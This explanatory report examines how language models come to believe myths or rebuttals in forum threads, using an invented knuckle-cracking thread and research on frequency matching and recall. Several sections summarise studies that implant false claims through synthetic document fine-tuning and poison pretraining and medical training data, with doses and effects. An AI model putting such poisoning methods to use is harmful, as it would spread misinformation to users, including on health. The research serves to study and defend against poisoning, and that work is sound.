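# How language models acquire beliefs from online arguments that mix myths and rebuttals

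## What a model learns from when it reads an argument

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Its developers train it by running it over a vast collection of documents, most of them from the web, and correcting its predictions. Many of these documents contain disagreements from forum threads, comment sections and question-and-answer sites. One person states a popular error, somebody objects, and others repeat the error anyway. Here, a *myth* is a false claim that many people repeat in much the same form, and a *rebuttal* is a statement that a claim is false, with or without evidence or a replacement explanation. Nothing in the basic training procedure refers to truth, so it is hard to say whether a model will learn the myth or the correction from these documents.

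### Predicting the next token

Models read text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) explains how a model predicts the next token, using the prompt "New Orleans is in". The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a long series of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a small neural network transforms each list separately. The model uses the last token's final list to compute a probability for every possible next token. A good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. To write text, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the prompt and runs the model again.

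Training uses the same computation. The model receives the start of a passage and predicts the next token, and the training program then shifts the model's internal numbers, its *weights*, so that the token which actually came next would have been a little more probable. The quantity that this process reduces is the *loss*. For one token it is

loss = −log p(actual next token | preceding text)

The loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. The loss is 0 for a probability of 1, about 0.69 for 0.5 and about 4.6 for 0.01. Training lowers the average loss over all the tokens in the collection.

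Suppose a model meets the same yes-or-no question many times, and 60 percent of the texts continue with "yes" and 40 percent with "no". If the model gives "yes" the probability p, its average loss is −0.6 log p − 0.4 log(1 − p), which is lowest, at 0.67, when p = 0.6. If "no" is correct and the model gives it a probability of 0.9, the average loss rises to 1.42. A model with no other information therefore does best by giving each answer a probability equal to its share of the training text, which is called *frequency matching*. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) point out in *TruthfulQA* that training can therefore reward a false answer if that answer is likely in the training text.

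The probability in the formula depends on all the preceding text, so a model can usually use other cues as well. If medical pages tend to continue with "no" and chatty ones with "yes", a model that can tell the two kinds of page apart will have the lowest loss. Herrmann and Levinstein add, more generally, that a system's goal does not determine how the system reaches it. Natural selection favoured reproduction, and people came to track the truth in some domains as a by-product. Prediction might likewise favour a model that keeps some internal record of what is true. This possibility is a reason to look for such a record, but it does not show that one exists.

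### In the weights and in the prompt

A thread can affect a model through its training text or through a prompt. Training on the thread changes the model's weights, and the change persists in every later conversation. If a user pastes the thread into a prompt, the weights don't change, and the effect lasts only while the text remains in the context. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) therefore distinguishes the model, which is a set of weights, from an instance, which is those weights plus the text in the context.

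Both routes operate during training. When the model predicts the seventh comment of a thread, the first six are in its context, and it can lower its loss by using them. Training can therefore teach the model how arguments usually proceed as well as what people claim in them.

Findings about one route may not hold for the other. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, placed invented facts in a tag in the prompt of Qwen3-8B, a small open model. On simple questions, the unmodified model presented the fact as its own knowledge only 9 percent of the time. When it went along with the fact, it nearly always named the prompt as the source, and words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in a readout of its internal activity. They then trained the model on documents about ten thousand other invented facts, each document preceded by a tag containing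 its fact. After that, the model presented facts it had never seen in training as its own knowledge 86 percent of the time. Training can evidently change how far a model takes its prompt at face value.

Training comes in stages. In *pretraining*, the first and largest, the model learns to predict the next token across the whole collection, which would include most of the comment threads. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller, chosen set of texts. For chatbots, developers add a step in which people rate several answers to the same prompt, and training then favours the kinds they rated higher. Many recent models also learn to reason at length before they answer. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, suspect that this reasoning training gives a model little incentive to criticise what it already believes, since longer reasoning hardly weakened the false claims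 they had implanted. A finished chatbot's answer about a myth therefore reflects both the forum text and the raters' preferences, and one answer alone will not show how much each contributed.

### A thread about knuckles

An invented example will make the rest easier to follow. Someone asks a forum whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, and ten comments follow.

| Comment | Writer | Content | Votes |
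|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | gardenpath | Says that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis | 41 |
| 2 | mo_k | Says the same, and credits a grandmother | 18 |
| 3 | tidepool | "No it doesn't." | 3 |
| 4 | rustybike | Repeats comment 1 almost word for word | 12 |
| 5 | gardenpath | Repeats the claim, more firmly | 9 |
| 6 | plainjane | "That's a myth." | 5 |
| 7 | haddock22 | Says everyone knows it causes arthritis | 7 |
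| 8 | r_ortega | Rebuts the claim with evidence | 15 |
| 9 | lowtide | Says it causes arthritis all the same | 4 |
| 10 | tidepool | "Wrong." | 1 |

Comment 8 reads: "Someone checked. Among 215 people with hand X-rays, 18 percent of those with arthritis cracked their knuckles, against 23 percent of those without. The noise has to do with a gas bubble in the joint fluid. Age and family history do raise the risk."

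The figures come from a real study, *Knuckle Cracking and Hand Osteoarthritis* (deWeber, Olszewski and Ortolano, 2011), which compared 135 patients aged 50 to 89 whose X-rays showed arthritis of the hand with 80 people whose X-rays did not. The exact shares of knuckle crackers were 18.0 percent in the group with arthritis and 23.2 percent in the group without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = .361). The study also found no link between arthritis and "crack-years", which are years of cracking multiplied by daily frequency, modeled on a smoker's pack-years. Each additional year of age multiplied the odds of arthritis by 1.20, and a family history multiplied them by 2.98. The study's weaknesses are that participants had to remember their own habits and that everyone in it had some reason to get a hand X-ray.

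Older work also found no link between knuckle cracking and arthritis, but it did report other hand problems. *Effect of habitual knuckle cracking on hand function* (Castellanos and Axelrod, 1990) examined 300 patients. According to *Does knuckle popping lead to arthritis?* (2016), an evidence review for family doctors, 12 of the 74 crackers and 36 of the 226 others had arthritis, or 16 percent of each group. The crackers, however, had more hand swelling and a weaker grip. Later studies did not confirm this. In *Effects of habitual knuckle cracking on metacarpal cartilage thickness and grip strength* (2017), 35 young crackers gripped about as hard as 35 matched controls, and the University of California reported that hand specialists who examined knuckle crackers found no problems in their joints. Arthritis UK's *Does cracking your knuckles cause arthritis?* (2025) still repeats the 1990 warning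 about swelling and grip, but advises that the habit is unlikely to cause arthritis. Comment 8 is reasonably well supported as long as it is limited to arthritis.

It is also right to be vague about what causes the noise. Researchers agree that a gas bubble is involved, but they disagree about whether the sound comes from its formation or its partial collapse. Kawchuk, Fryer and colleagues (2015), in *Real-Time Visualization of Joint Cavitation*, used MRI to film ten of one man's joints and saw a gas cavity form at the moment of the crack and stay there. Chandran Suja and Barakat (2018), in *A Mathematical Model for the Sounds Produced by Knuckle Cracking*, replied that imaging at a few frames a second is too slow to settle the question, and that in their model the partial collapse of a bubble produces the right sound and leaves a small bubble behind.

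The myth that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis is understandable. deWeber and colleagues point out that, in laboratory tests, the force needed to crack a knuckle exceeds the energy that can damage cartilage, so someone reasoning from mechanics alone might well expect arthritis.

### What a learner could use

The simplest thing a model could take from the thread is a count of each side's support, which depends on what is counted. The myth leads six to four in comments, five to three in distinct writers (gardenpath and tidepool each post twice), and 91 to 24 in votes. Votes and user names can reach a model only if whoever prepared the training text left them in.

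The denials "No it doesn't" and "Wrong" contain less information than they seem to, because they don't name what they reject. A model must connect them to the comments above to use them. Only comment 8 contains information, about X-rays, bubbles and family history, that a model could learn without the other comments. Comment 8 also gives numbers, a feature of style that may go with reliability elsewhere in the training text. Any feature that predicts reliability in this way, such as a name, a web address or a way of spelling, is a *source signal*. The name gardenpath could be one too, if it appears in other threads on comments that are usually wrong.

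The evidence on how source and order affect models comes only from texts in the prompt. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) gave 13 open models conflicting information from invented sources. The models preferred government and newspaper sources to individual people and social media, but repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse the preference. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of media literacy, Llama models strongly favored earlier sources and GPT-4o often favored the last one, while order usually made little difference to the Gemma models. If similar effects occur when models learn from training data, gardenpath's early and repeated comments have an advantage, but these experiments cannot show whether they do.

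The evidence on comment threads is mostly indirect. Researchers seem not to have run a controlled experiment in which they trained models on real threads and varied who said what, but they have worked with simpler materials. The main training collections in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) contain each problem exactly twice, once with the right answer and once with a corrupted one, with no conversation between them. Slocum and colleagues trained models on documents that all took the false claim for granted, so none contained a rebuttal. Results like these can separate influences that a thread mixes together, but applying them to threads requires an inference that is shakier for votes or reply order than for plain repetition.

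### What counts as a belief

In this report, a model's *belief* is its tendency, as shown by tests, to answer and reason as if a claim were true. Using the word this way implies nothing about whether the model has experiences.

Some philosophers and scientists would still reject the word "belief". One objection is that a model only predicts sequences of words. Keeling and Street (2024) raise a subtler one in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*. They think it plausible that models have degrees of confidence, but warn that the usual experiments may not measure them. In defence of the word, *AI Wellbeing* (2025) notes that most theories of belief don't require conscious experience. Smolin and Wilder offer a practical defence. They asked models 16 differently framed questions about each of hundreds of cases, such as whether a patient should have a kidney test, and checked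 whether a single inferred number, interpreted as a degree of belief, could predict the answers. It predicted them well for the most capable models and much less well for weaker ones. They concede that a sceptic can accept all of this and still reject the word, but the disposition is what matters for predicting what a model will say about knuckles.

Five kinds of test can show what a model has learned from an argument. The most direct compares the probabilities that the model gives to rival statements. Lin and colleagues computed the likelihood of each true and false reference answer to a question, then calculated the true answers' share of the total. When one question asked about cracking your knuckles a lot, GPT-3, OpenAI's large model at the time, answered that you may develop arthritis. Wording can distort such comparisons. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*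 points out that if half the training answers are correct and identical, while the false half is spread over N different forms, a frequency-matching model gives the correct string a probability of 0.5 and each false one 0.5/N. The true answer then scores higher than each false one even if the model has no preference for truth. In the knuckle thread, the bias favors the myth, which has one wording, while the four rejections are all worded differently.

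An open question, such as "Does cracking your knuckles do any harm?", avoids fixed wordings. A second model or a person then judges which side the answer takes. But one answer is a small sample. When Smolin and Wilder let two models reason several times about the same case and then asked for a probability, about half the variation in the replies came from which line of reasoning the model happened to write.

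A claim that a model has only memorised may never affect its answers unless someone asks about it, so Slocum and colleagues also test indirect reasoning. They implanted the falsehood that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, then asked for smart oven software or an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, and checked which temperature the answer was based on. A similar test for the knuckle-cracking myth could ask for advice for a pianist worried about her hands, and check whether the model tells her to stop cracking her knuckles.

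Slocum and colleagues also tested whether models would keep a false claim when challenged. They told models to distrust what they had learned, had them look for errors in texts that repeated the claim, and set a second model to argue against them over four turns. Models tended to abandon claims that came only from the prompt. They mostly kept claims trained into their weights by *synthetic document fine-tuning* (training on many machine-written documents that treat a claim as true), except where those claims contradicted basic knowledge. Results can also differ between tests. One model used an implanted inverse-cube law of gravity to solve physics problems, yet identified the same law as false when asked to criticise a text containing it. The knuckle myth, with its respectable-sounding mechanism, seems more like the false claims that models kept.

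In the last of the five tests, researchers record a model's internal activity on statements known to be true or false and look for a *truth direction*, a direction in that activity that separates the two. They then check which side a new statement falls on. The results are perhaps the easiest of the five to misread. Slocum and colleagues could tell most implanted falsehoods from real knowledge this way, but caution that a difference need not mean disbelief, since it may only reflect the odd style of the training documents. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), true and false swapped sides during role-play for questions tied to the conversation, but not for general questions. Herrmann and Levinstein recall that one early method scored above 80 percent on common facts but between 40 and 60 percent once the test included sentences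 containing "not".

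## How repetition turns a claim into a recalled fact

A model must be able to produce the knuckle myth unaided before it can treat the myth as true. If the prompt is only "Cracking your knuckles causes", with no thread in the context, the model can produce "arthritis" only from its weights. This is called *factual recall*, even when the claim is false.

### From a subject to its attribute

Researchers who study recall usually split a fact into three parts. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) use a name, an attribute and a value, such as "Anya Forger", "birthday" and "October 2, 1996". For the myth that knuckle cracking causes arthritis, the name would be knuckle cracking, the attribute would be its effect on the joints, and the value would be arthritis.

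Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, summarise how a model recalls a fact about a named person. Attention in the first layer combines the tokens of the name at the position of the last one, so that a single list of numbers represents the whole name. The small neural networks in the following layers work like a lookup table, using that list as the key and adding to it the values that training has tied to the name, such as a birthday, an employer and a city. A late attention layer then picks out the value that fits the rest of the sentence and carries it to the position where the model predicts the next token. The model looks up the same entry for "Anya Forger was born on" and "Anya Forger works for", and only this last step differs.

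The association works better in one direction than in the other. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) counted how often people and places occur in the public training text of OLMo, a family of open models, and asked the models to judge facts that are true in either order. One set concerned marriages in which one spouse's name occurs more than 100,000 times and the other's fewer than 1,000. A 32-billion-parameter OLMo model recognised 71 percent of these marriages when the question began with the famous spouse, but 45 percent when it began with the obscure one. The gap shrank as the rarer name became more common and disappeared when both names were frequent. The researchers suspect that famous names tend to come first in sentences, so the model gets more practice in going from the famous name to the obscure one.

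People also usually state the knuckle myth in one order, writing that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis and seldom starting with arthritis. A model might therefore repeat the myth when asked about knuckle cracking, but not mention knuckle cracking when asked what causes arthritis. This is an extrapolation, because these experiments concern settled facts about named people and places, while people dispute the effect of knuckle cracking.

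### Why the loss leads to frequency matching

Frequency matching, in which a model with no other cue gives each answer its share of the text, follows from the way training changes the weights. Suppose that ten short pages each ask whether knuckle cracking causes arthritis, and that six answer "yes" and four answer "no", the same split as in the thread. Let n(a) be the number of pages that give answer a, and q(a) the probability that the model gives to it. Each page with answer a raises the model's score for a by an amount proportional to 1 − q(a), which is how far the prediction fell short. Every other page lowers that score by an amount proportional to q(a). Training settles where the two cancel:

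n(a) × (1 − q(a)) = (total − n(a)) × q(a)

This simplifies to

q(a) = n(a) / total

For the myth, q is 6/10, or 0.6. At that probability, six upward pushes of 0.4 and four downward pushes of 0.6 each total 2.4, so they cancel. The upward pushes would total more than the downward ones at a lower probability, and less at a higher one.

Zucchet and colleagues observed a stage of training that closely fits this rule. They trained a small model on biographies of invented people, each with six attributes, and tracked the loss on the attribute values. Very early in training, the model learned how common each value was across the population, but nothing about any particular person. If 200 birthplaces were equally common, a model at this stage would give each a probability of 1/200, and its loss would be log 200, about 5.3.

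The chatbot program still has to use these probabilities to pick an answer. If it draws answers in proportion to their probabilities, the myth appears six times in ten. Most programs have a setting called *temperature*, T. They raise each probability to the power 1/T and rescale the results to add up to 1, so a temperature below 1 makes the likeliest answer even more likely. At a temperature of zero, the program always picks the likeliest answer.

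| Myth's share of the training text | Myth's share of answers, T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 16% | 0% |
| 45% | 45% | 40% | 0% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 100% |
| 90% | 90% | 99% | 100% |

With a 6 to 4 split, a model that always chooses the likeliest answer returns the myth every time. If two of the six pages supporting the myth rebutted it instead, the model would never return it. With more than two rival answers, the leading one does not need a majority. He and colleagues tested their models this way, at a temperature of zero, as many researchers do. Such a test shows which answer is likeliest but not by how much, so a model that slightly favors an answer can get the same score as one that strongly favors it.

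The six statements of the myth in the ten-comment thread should affect the model less than six statements on separate pages would, though nobody seems to have measured how much less. Comment 4, for example, repeats comment 1 almost word for word, so the model can predict much of its wording by attending to the earlier text. Words that the model already predicts well hardly change its weights.

### How many exposures a fact needs

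Frequency matching describes where training would settle if every claim came up often enough, but many claims don't. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) took trivia questions, such as "In what city was Dante born?", and counted the training documents that mention both the subject of the question and its answer, in this case Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, among the largest open models at the time, answered 25 percent correctly when there were about 10 such documents and more than 55 percent when there were about 10,000. People who could see the background text did best on the questions with the fewest such documents, so those questions were not simply harder.

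To check that the documents were the cause, Kandpal and colleagues deleted those relevant to a sample of questions, about 30 percent of the collection, and trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model with and without them. Accuracy fell most on questions that originally had many relevant documents. The models are long out of date, but *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) still describes rare knowledge as something that models lose or distort.

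This way of counting is less useful for arguments because it includes any document that mentions both Dante and Florence, whatever claims the document contains about them. Kandpal and colleagues checked 300 of the documents by hand, and 33 percent contained the answer while another 27 percent contained something relevant. A count of pages that mention both knuckle cracking and arthritis would likewise include every page whose writer denies the link.

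Allen-Zhu and Li controlled how often each fact appeared in training by training models from scratch on invented biographies. They calculated how many bits of information a model must have stored to predict the biographies as well as it did. A birthplace drawn at random from 200 cities, for example, carries log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter (one of the numbers that make up a model's weights) when each fact appeared 1,000 times, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain. Irrelevant text in the training mix can lower this capacity sharply, but source labels can restore much of it.

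A thousand exposures is not many for a common fact. Allen-Zhu and Li think it plausible that a single pass through a crawl of the web presents the capital of the United States a million times. Their figures are averages over many facts that never contradict each other, so they do not show how likely a model is to store one disputed claim. They do suggest that a large model is unlikely to lack the capacity to store a popular myth, since the answer to a yes-or-no question contains at most one bit of information.

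What happens between exposures also matters. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) continued pretraining partly trained OLMo models on the usual text, with a few added passages about invented subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars. They showed the model a passage ten times, 100 training steps apart, where a step is one update of the weights. After every step, they measured the probability the model assigned to key phrases.

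The probability jumped after each encounter, then sank again while the model trained on other things. Most of the loss came early, and the model lost about the same fraction of its gain with each tenfold increase in the number of steps. If the next encounter comes before the gain fades completely, the gains accumulate until the model can produce the fact. If the interval is longer, each encounter starts from nothing, and further training doesn't help. Chang and colleagues call the limiting interval the *learnability threshold*. They estimated it by extending their forgetting curves, and they expect it to vary with the type of fact and with how many related facts the text contains. It also depends on the training set-up. When they updated the weights on 128 passages at a time instead of 2,048, the models forgot faster, and facts had to recur more often to be retained.

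A model sees all of a thread's repetitions of a claim at one point in training. This hardly matters for the myth that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, because the model will soon see it again on other pages. But a long argument about an obscure claim on a single page may teach the model less than a passing remark that recurs on thousands of pages.

A model may retain almost nothing from exposures very early in training. Zucchet and colleagues trained a model on biographies and found that, after it learned the overall frequencies, its loss plateaued for a long time, and for longer when the biographies covered more people. During the plateau, the model was building the attention pathway that connects a name to its values. They confirmed the pathway's role by giving a fresh model the attention patterns of a trained one, which removed the plateau. Making some people much more common than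 others shortened the plateau, because the model could build the pathway on the common cases, but it then learned the rare people more slowly. Web text is also very uneven, so models should learn the most popular claims first, whether true or false.

### Copies and restatements

Repetition can mean the same sentence again or the same claim in new words. Zucchet and colleagues distinguish two results, memorisation and knowledge. A model has memorised the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" if it can only reproduce it, and knows the fact if it can use the information in any wording. To measure knowledge alone, they tested their model on facts about people, using sentence patterns it had never seen for the person in question.

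Chang and colleagues found that ten exact copies of a passage raised the probability of its key phrases more than ten paraphrases did, even when the test was a paraphrase. But the models forgot the copied passages faster, and by the end of the run, 2,000 steps after the start, copies and paraphrases had similar effects. With exact copies, the models also remained better at the original sentence than at a reworded one, but this gap almost vanished with paraphrases.

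Allen-Zhu and Li count both reworded and verbatim repetitions of a biography as exposures. In their main data, each attribute has 50 possible sentence patterns and the order of sentences varies, so a thousand exposures almost never include the same biography twice. In another version, the model is trained on one fixed biography of each person a thousand times. They report that models store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter with all their kinds of data. But according to Chang and colleagues, earlier work by Allen-Zhu and Li showed that a model retrieves its knowledge reliably only if its training data varies the wording.

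The knuckle myth usually appears in one form, as in comments 1 and 4. These experiments suggest that this should make a model very good at completing the familiar sentence, but help less when the question looks different, as with the pianist who is worried about her hands. People who retell the myth in their own words, as mo_k does in the comment about the grandmother, probably do more to make the model apply it to such questions. All the experiments in this area used claims that nothing in the training text contradicted, so they show how repetition works without rebuttals.

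### The dose that implants a false claim

A myth often has to displace something the model already knows. Slocum and colleagues give the most detailed figures on how much text this takes. They implanted false claims by synthetic document fine-tuning, starting with several paragraphs that describe a world in which the claim is true. A language model proposes types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, then ideas for each type, and then writes the documents, which average about 500 tokens. The documents are then critiqued and revised. The standard set has 40,000 documents, or about 20 million tokens, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. Models trained without those pages and without a short marker at the start of each synthetic document tended to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations.

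Slocum and colleagues then varied the number of documents (500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000). The models typically began to favor the false claim between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. At 10,000, their answers to open questions matched most of the false but conceivable claims, such as a false report about a golfer's career or a technical error about Roman concrete. Belief in claims that contradict basic science or history, such as an inverse-cube law of gravity, kept rising with more documents.

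The best predictor of success was the probability the model assigned to the false answer before training. Across 24 claims, it accounted for about 60 percent of the variation on most tests. The model's rating of a claim's plausibility, on a scale from 1 to 10, was a much weaker predictor. If the same holds in pretraining, a myth that already has some probability needs less text to gain more.

Slocum and colleagues kept the number of training documents at 40,000 and varied how many different instructions had produced them. When asked directly about the claim, models trained on paraphrases of the basic description endorsed it about as readily as models trained on more varied documents. They were much worse at applying it to related matters, but this ability improved greatly as the documents became more diverse. For plausible claims, repeating a smaller set of documents many times worked about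 as well as using new ones. It worked less well for an implausible claim. In one case, agreement fell from 80 to 50 percent when the researchers replaced 40,000 distinct documents with repeated passes over 2,000.

Consistency and plain statement of the claim mattered more than how realistic the documents looked, and a thread is usually neither consistent nor plain. Conversations between a user and an assistant taught the false claim as well as documents did, as long as the model trained on both sides, so a thread's format alone should not prevent a model from learning a claim. But everything in these conversations and documents supported the false claim.

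Repetition also matters in fine-tuning, which comes last and concentrates on one subject. Zucchet and colleagues found that fine-tuning their model on new people destroyed much of what it had learned about the old ones within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in some of the old biographies only partly prevented this. A claim implanted by fine-tuning may therefore take hold more easily than a claim of the same length scattered through pretraining, where text on other subjects keeps arriving.

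### False claims planted in larger collections

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka's *Layer of Truth* (2025) comes closest to testing a split like the one in the thread. The researchers continued pretraining Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on text about 52 well-established facts. They paired each fact with a false alternative, such as hockey players hitting a ball instead of a puck, or the tiger being the fastest animal instead of the cheetah. The texts imitated encyclopedias, news, academic prose, social media and forum posts, and the researchers varied the proportion that supported the false alternative.

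When 10 percent of the text was false, the models gave the false answer 5 to 9 percent of the time. This rose to 27 to 33 percent when half the text was false, and to more than 55 percent when 90 or 100 percent was. Another 25 to 35 percent of answers typically didn't clearly match either side. At an even split, then, about a third to a half of the answers were correct. This is close to the tie that frequency matching predicts, perhaps with some advantage for what the models already knew.

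Most switches came suddenly, after long periods in which the preferred answer stayed the same. Churina and colleagues interpret this as a threshold that repetition has to cross. Their measure may exaggerate how sudden the switches were, because it records only which answer is more likely, so a steady drift in probability looks like a jump when one answer overtakes the other. When all the text was false, a visible shift appeared after about 1,000 steps. The main text gives this as roughly 100,000 tokens, but the step size in the appendix implies up to a million, or about 20,000 for each of the 52 facts.

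These models also deteriorated in other ways. Early in training, they could justify the false answers in coherent sentences. Later, the justifications broke down into loops and fragments, and scores on a test of common-sense reasoning fell sharply. Concrete, common facts shifted the most in these models, whereas Slocum and colleagues found that claims that contradict basic knowledge were the hardest to implant. The two groups used different tests and models of very different sizes, so the results may not conflict, but they leave it unclear whether well-known facts are harder to change.

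In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) planted false claims in the pretraining data itself. They trained models of 0.6 to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 percent of which were planted text. To study beliefs, they wrote dialogues in which an assistant always favors one side of a comparison. Fifty comparisons were between products, such as two brands of printer, and 50 were factual, with the assistant always favoring the wrong answer. Each comparison had 40 questions for training and 10 different ones for testing.

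After the usual chatbot training, the models still favored the planted answers more often than models trained without the planted text. One 7-billion-parameter model answered that Texas is slightly smaller than California and gave areas for both states that fit that claim. Zhang and colleagues also report an effect at 0.001 percent, but in that case a hidden phrase made a model write gibberish. They did not test beliefs at that dose.

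In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber and colleagues replaced one in every 100,000 tokens (0.001 percent) of The Pile, a widely used training collection, with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to spread medical errors. A review, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (2025), reports that the effect was modest, with 4.8 percent more harmful completions and no change on standard language benchmarks.

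### Share or absolute count

The tiny percentages in these studies are shares of the whole collection, while frequency matching concerns shares among the texts that answer the same question. Few web pages compare the areas of Texas and California, so the planted dialogues may well have outnumbered the honest ones, even at 0.1 percent of the total. The same could be true of medicine. The supplement by Alber and colleagues shows that depression, strokes and blood pressure appear often in The Pile, but that the names of specific medicines are among its rarest medical terms. A thousand false pages could therefore make up most of the text about a rare medicine, but not about blood pressure.

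The absolute count must matter too. Otherwise, one false page on a subject that nobody else had written about would be enough to teach a model the claim, which is very unlikely given the forgetting that Chang and colleagues measured. Count and share could both matter if the number and spacing of the encounters determine whether a model stores anything about a subject, and the share determines which answer becomes most likely. With too few encounters, the model would fall back on the usual answers to questions of that kind, like the early model of Zucchet and colleagues that had learned the common birthplaces but not the people.

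Rough arithmetic supports the idea that the number of planted tokens matters. If Zhang and colleagues divided their 100 million planted tokens evenly among the comparisons, each comparison received 1 or 2 million, depending on whether the products and the facts went into the same model. Slocum and colleagues saw belief emerge at a similar amount, 1 to 5 million tokens, even though the planted text made up a thousandth of one training mix and half of the other. The agreement could be a coincidence, since Zhang and colleagues tested only one amount of planted text for beliefs and measured a weaker effect, which was a change in which of two answers the model was more likely to give.

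None of these experiments cleanly separates the effect of the number of false texts from the effect of their share. Churina and colleagues kept the total amount of text constant, so each added false text replaced a true one. Slocum and colleagues added false documents without adding true ones, which also raised the false share of all the text the model had seen on the subject. They cite work by Kang and Choi (2023) suggesting that models resolve conflicting claims by frequency, but frequency can mean either a count or a share. A clean test would double the true and false texts together and, in a separate comparison, change the ratio between them while keeping the total constant.

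If the combined account is right, training on a larger collection of the same kind of text would give a model more of both the myth and its denials, which would make the 6 to 4 split firmer without changing it. Kandpal and colleagues found that five large collections resemble each other, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 in how much text each contained on the same trivia questions. Whether the split stays at 6 to 4 depends on the tally's assumption that "That's a myth" counts against the claim exactly as much as one repetition counts for it. The texts of Churina and colleagues don't test this assumption, because the true side always stated its own answer and nobody replied to anyone else.

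## What a rebuttal adds to a model's knowledge

A rebuttal may not cancel exactly one repetition of a myth, because most rebuttals contain many of the same tokens as the myth. Its effect on a model's knowledge therefore depends on which predictions it changes.

### A denial, token by token

The sentence "Cracking your knuckles does not cause arthritis" rebuts a myth. By the fourth word, a model trained on many repetitions of that myth will assign high probability to particular next words. The probabilities below are invented, but the losses are calculated from them. The last column is 1 minus each token's probability, which is the size of the upward push on that token's score.

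| Next token | Probability before training | Loss | Upward push |
|---|---|---|---|
| does | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| not | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| cause | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| arthritis | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.30 |

When a model trains on the rebuttal "X does not cause Y", the largest update comes from "does", the word where the sentence departs from the myth "X causes Y". The model learns almost nothing from "not", even though a reader would say that word carries the denial. In a plain statement, "not" nearly always follows "does", so the model already predicts it.

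The last row undermines the rebuttal because it makes "arthritis" more probable after a phrase about knuckle cracking, as repeating the myth would. If a model uses the same internal representation of knuckle cracking in both cases, part of that increase should carry over to the prompt "Cracking your knuckles causes". The model could also learn to expect "arthritis" only after "does not cause", which would be harmless. Nobody seems to have measured how much each effect contributes.

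A little bookkeeping shows why it matters. Suppose that one rebuttal strengthens the myth as much as *a* repetitions of it would, and strengthens the correct answer as much as *b* plain statements of that answer would. With m repetitions and k rebuttals, frequency matching gives the myth a share of

(m + ak) / (m + ak + bk)

The tally of 6 to 4 assumes that a is 0 and b is 1. Other values give quite different results for the same thread.

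| a | b | Myth's share with 6 repetitions and 4 rebuttals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 71% |
| 1 | 0 | 100% |

Each further rebuttal pulls the share towards a / (a + b), which is one half if a and b are both 1. More rebuttals would then weaken a myth that most pages support but strengthen one that only 30 percent of pages support. Rebutting an obscure myth could in principle spread it.

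To test a rebuttal, therefore, one asks the model a neutral question that hints at neither answer, such as "Does cracking your knuckles cause arthritis?" The rebuttal has helped if "no" is more probable after training than before. By this test, even a short reply may help more than it seems to. tidepool's "No it doesn't" comes below the original question, so training on it raises the probability of "No" after that question, though with two comments supporting the myth in between.

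### The verdict and the reply

A model can learn from "That's a myth" both that a claim is false and that others tend to object when someone makes it. Learning that the claim is false changes the model's answer to a neutral question, but learning that others object changes only what it predicts after someone has stated the claim.

A model can learn to object to a claim without learning that the claim is false, and the reverse is also possible. A model that has learned only to object could tell one user that knuckle cracking causes arthritis, then disagree when the next user says the same thing. Threads seem well suited to teaching the objection, because it nearly always appears below the claim. Separating replies from the comments they answer would change this, but a reply like "Wrong" would then have nothing to refer to.

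Fine-tuning experiments suggest that it is easy to teach a model to object to false information. In *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning* (2025), false information in the prompt lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 98 to 86 percent. Telling the model to correct such errors raised accuracy only to 88 percent, while fine-tuning it on examples that began with a factual correction raised accuracy to 96 percent. The fine-tuned model offered a correction every time, but at most 80 percent of its corrections were factual, so it had learned to object more reliably than it had learned to supply the right information.

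Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025) used corrections on a larger scale in *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*. They paired each of 1,611 false claims about politics, health and science with a fact-checker's correction, then added 30,609 ordinary questions and answers, which made up the other 95 percent of the examples. They fine-tuned four open models, with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, on this mixture. The models then rejected 76 percent of 200 false claims that were not in the training set, up from 46 percent before fine-tuning. Their average score on TruthfulQA, the test by Lin and colleagues, rose from 40 to 52.5 percent.

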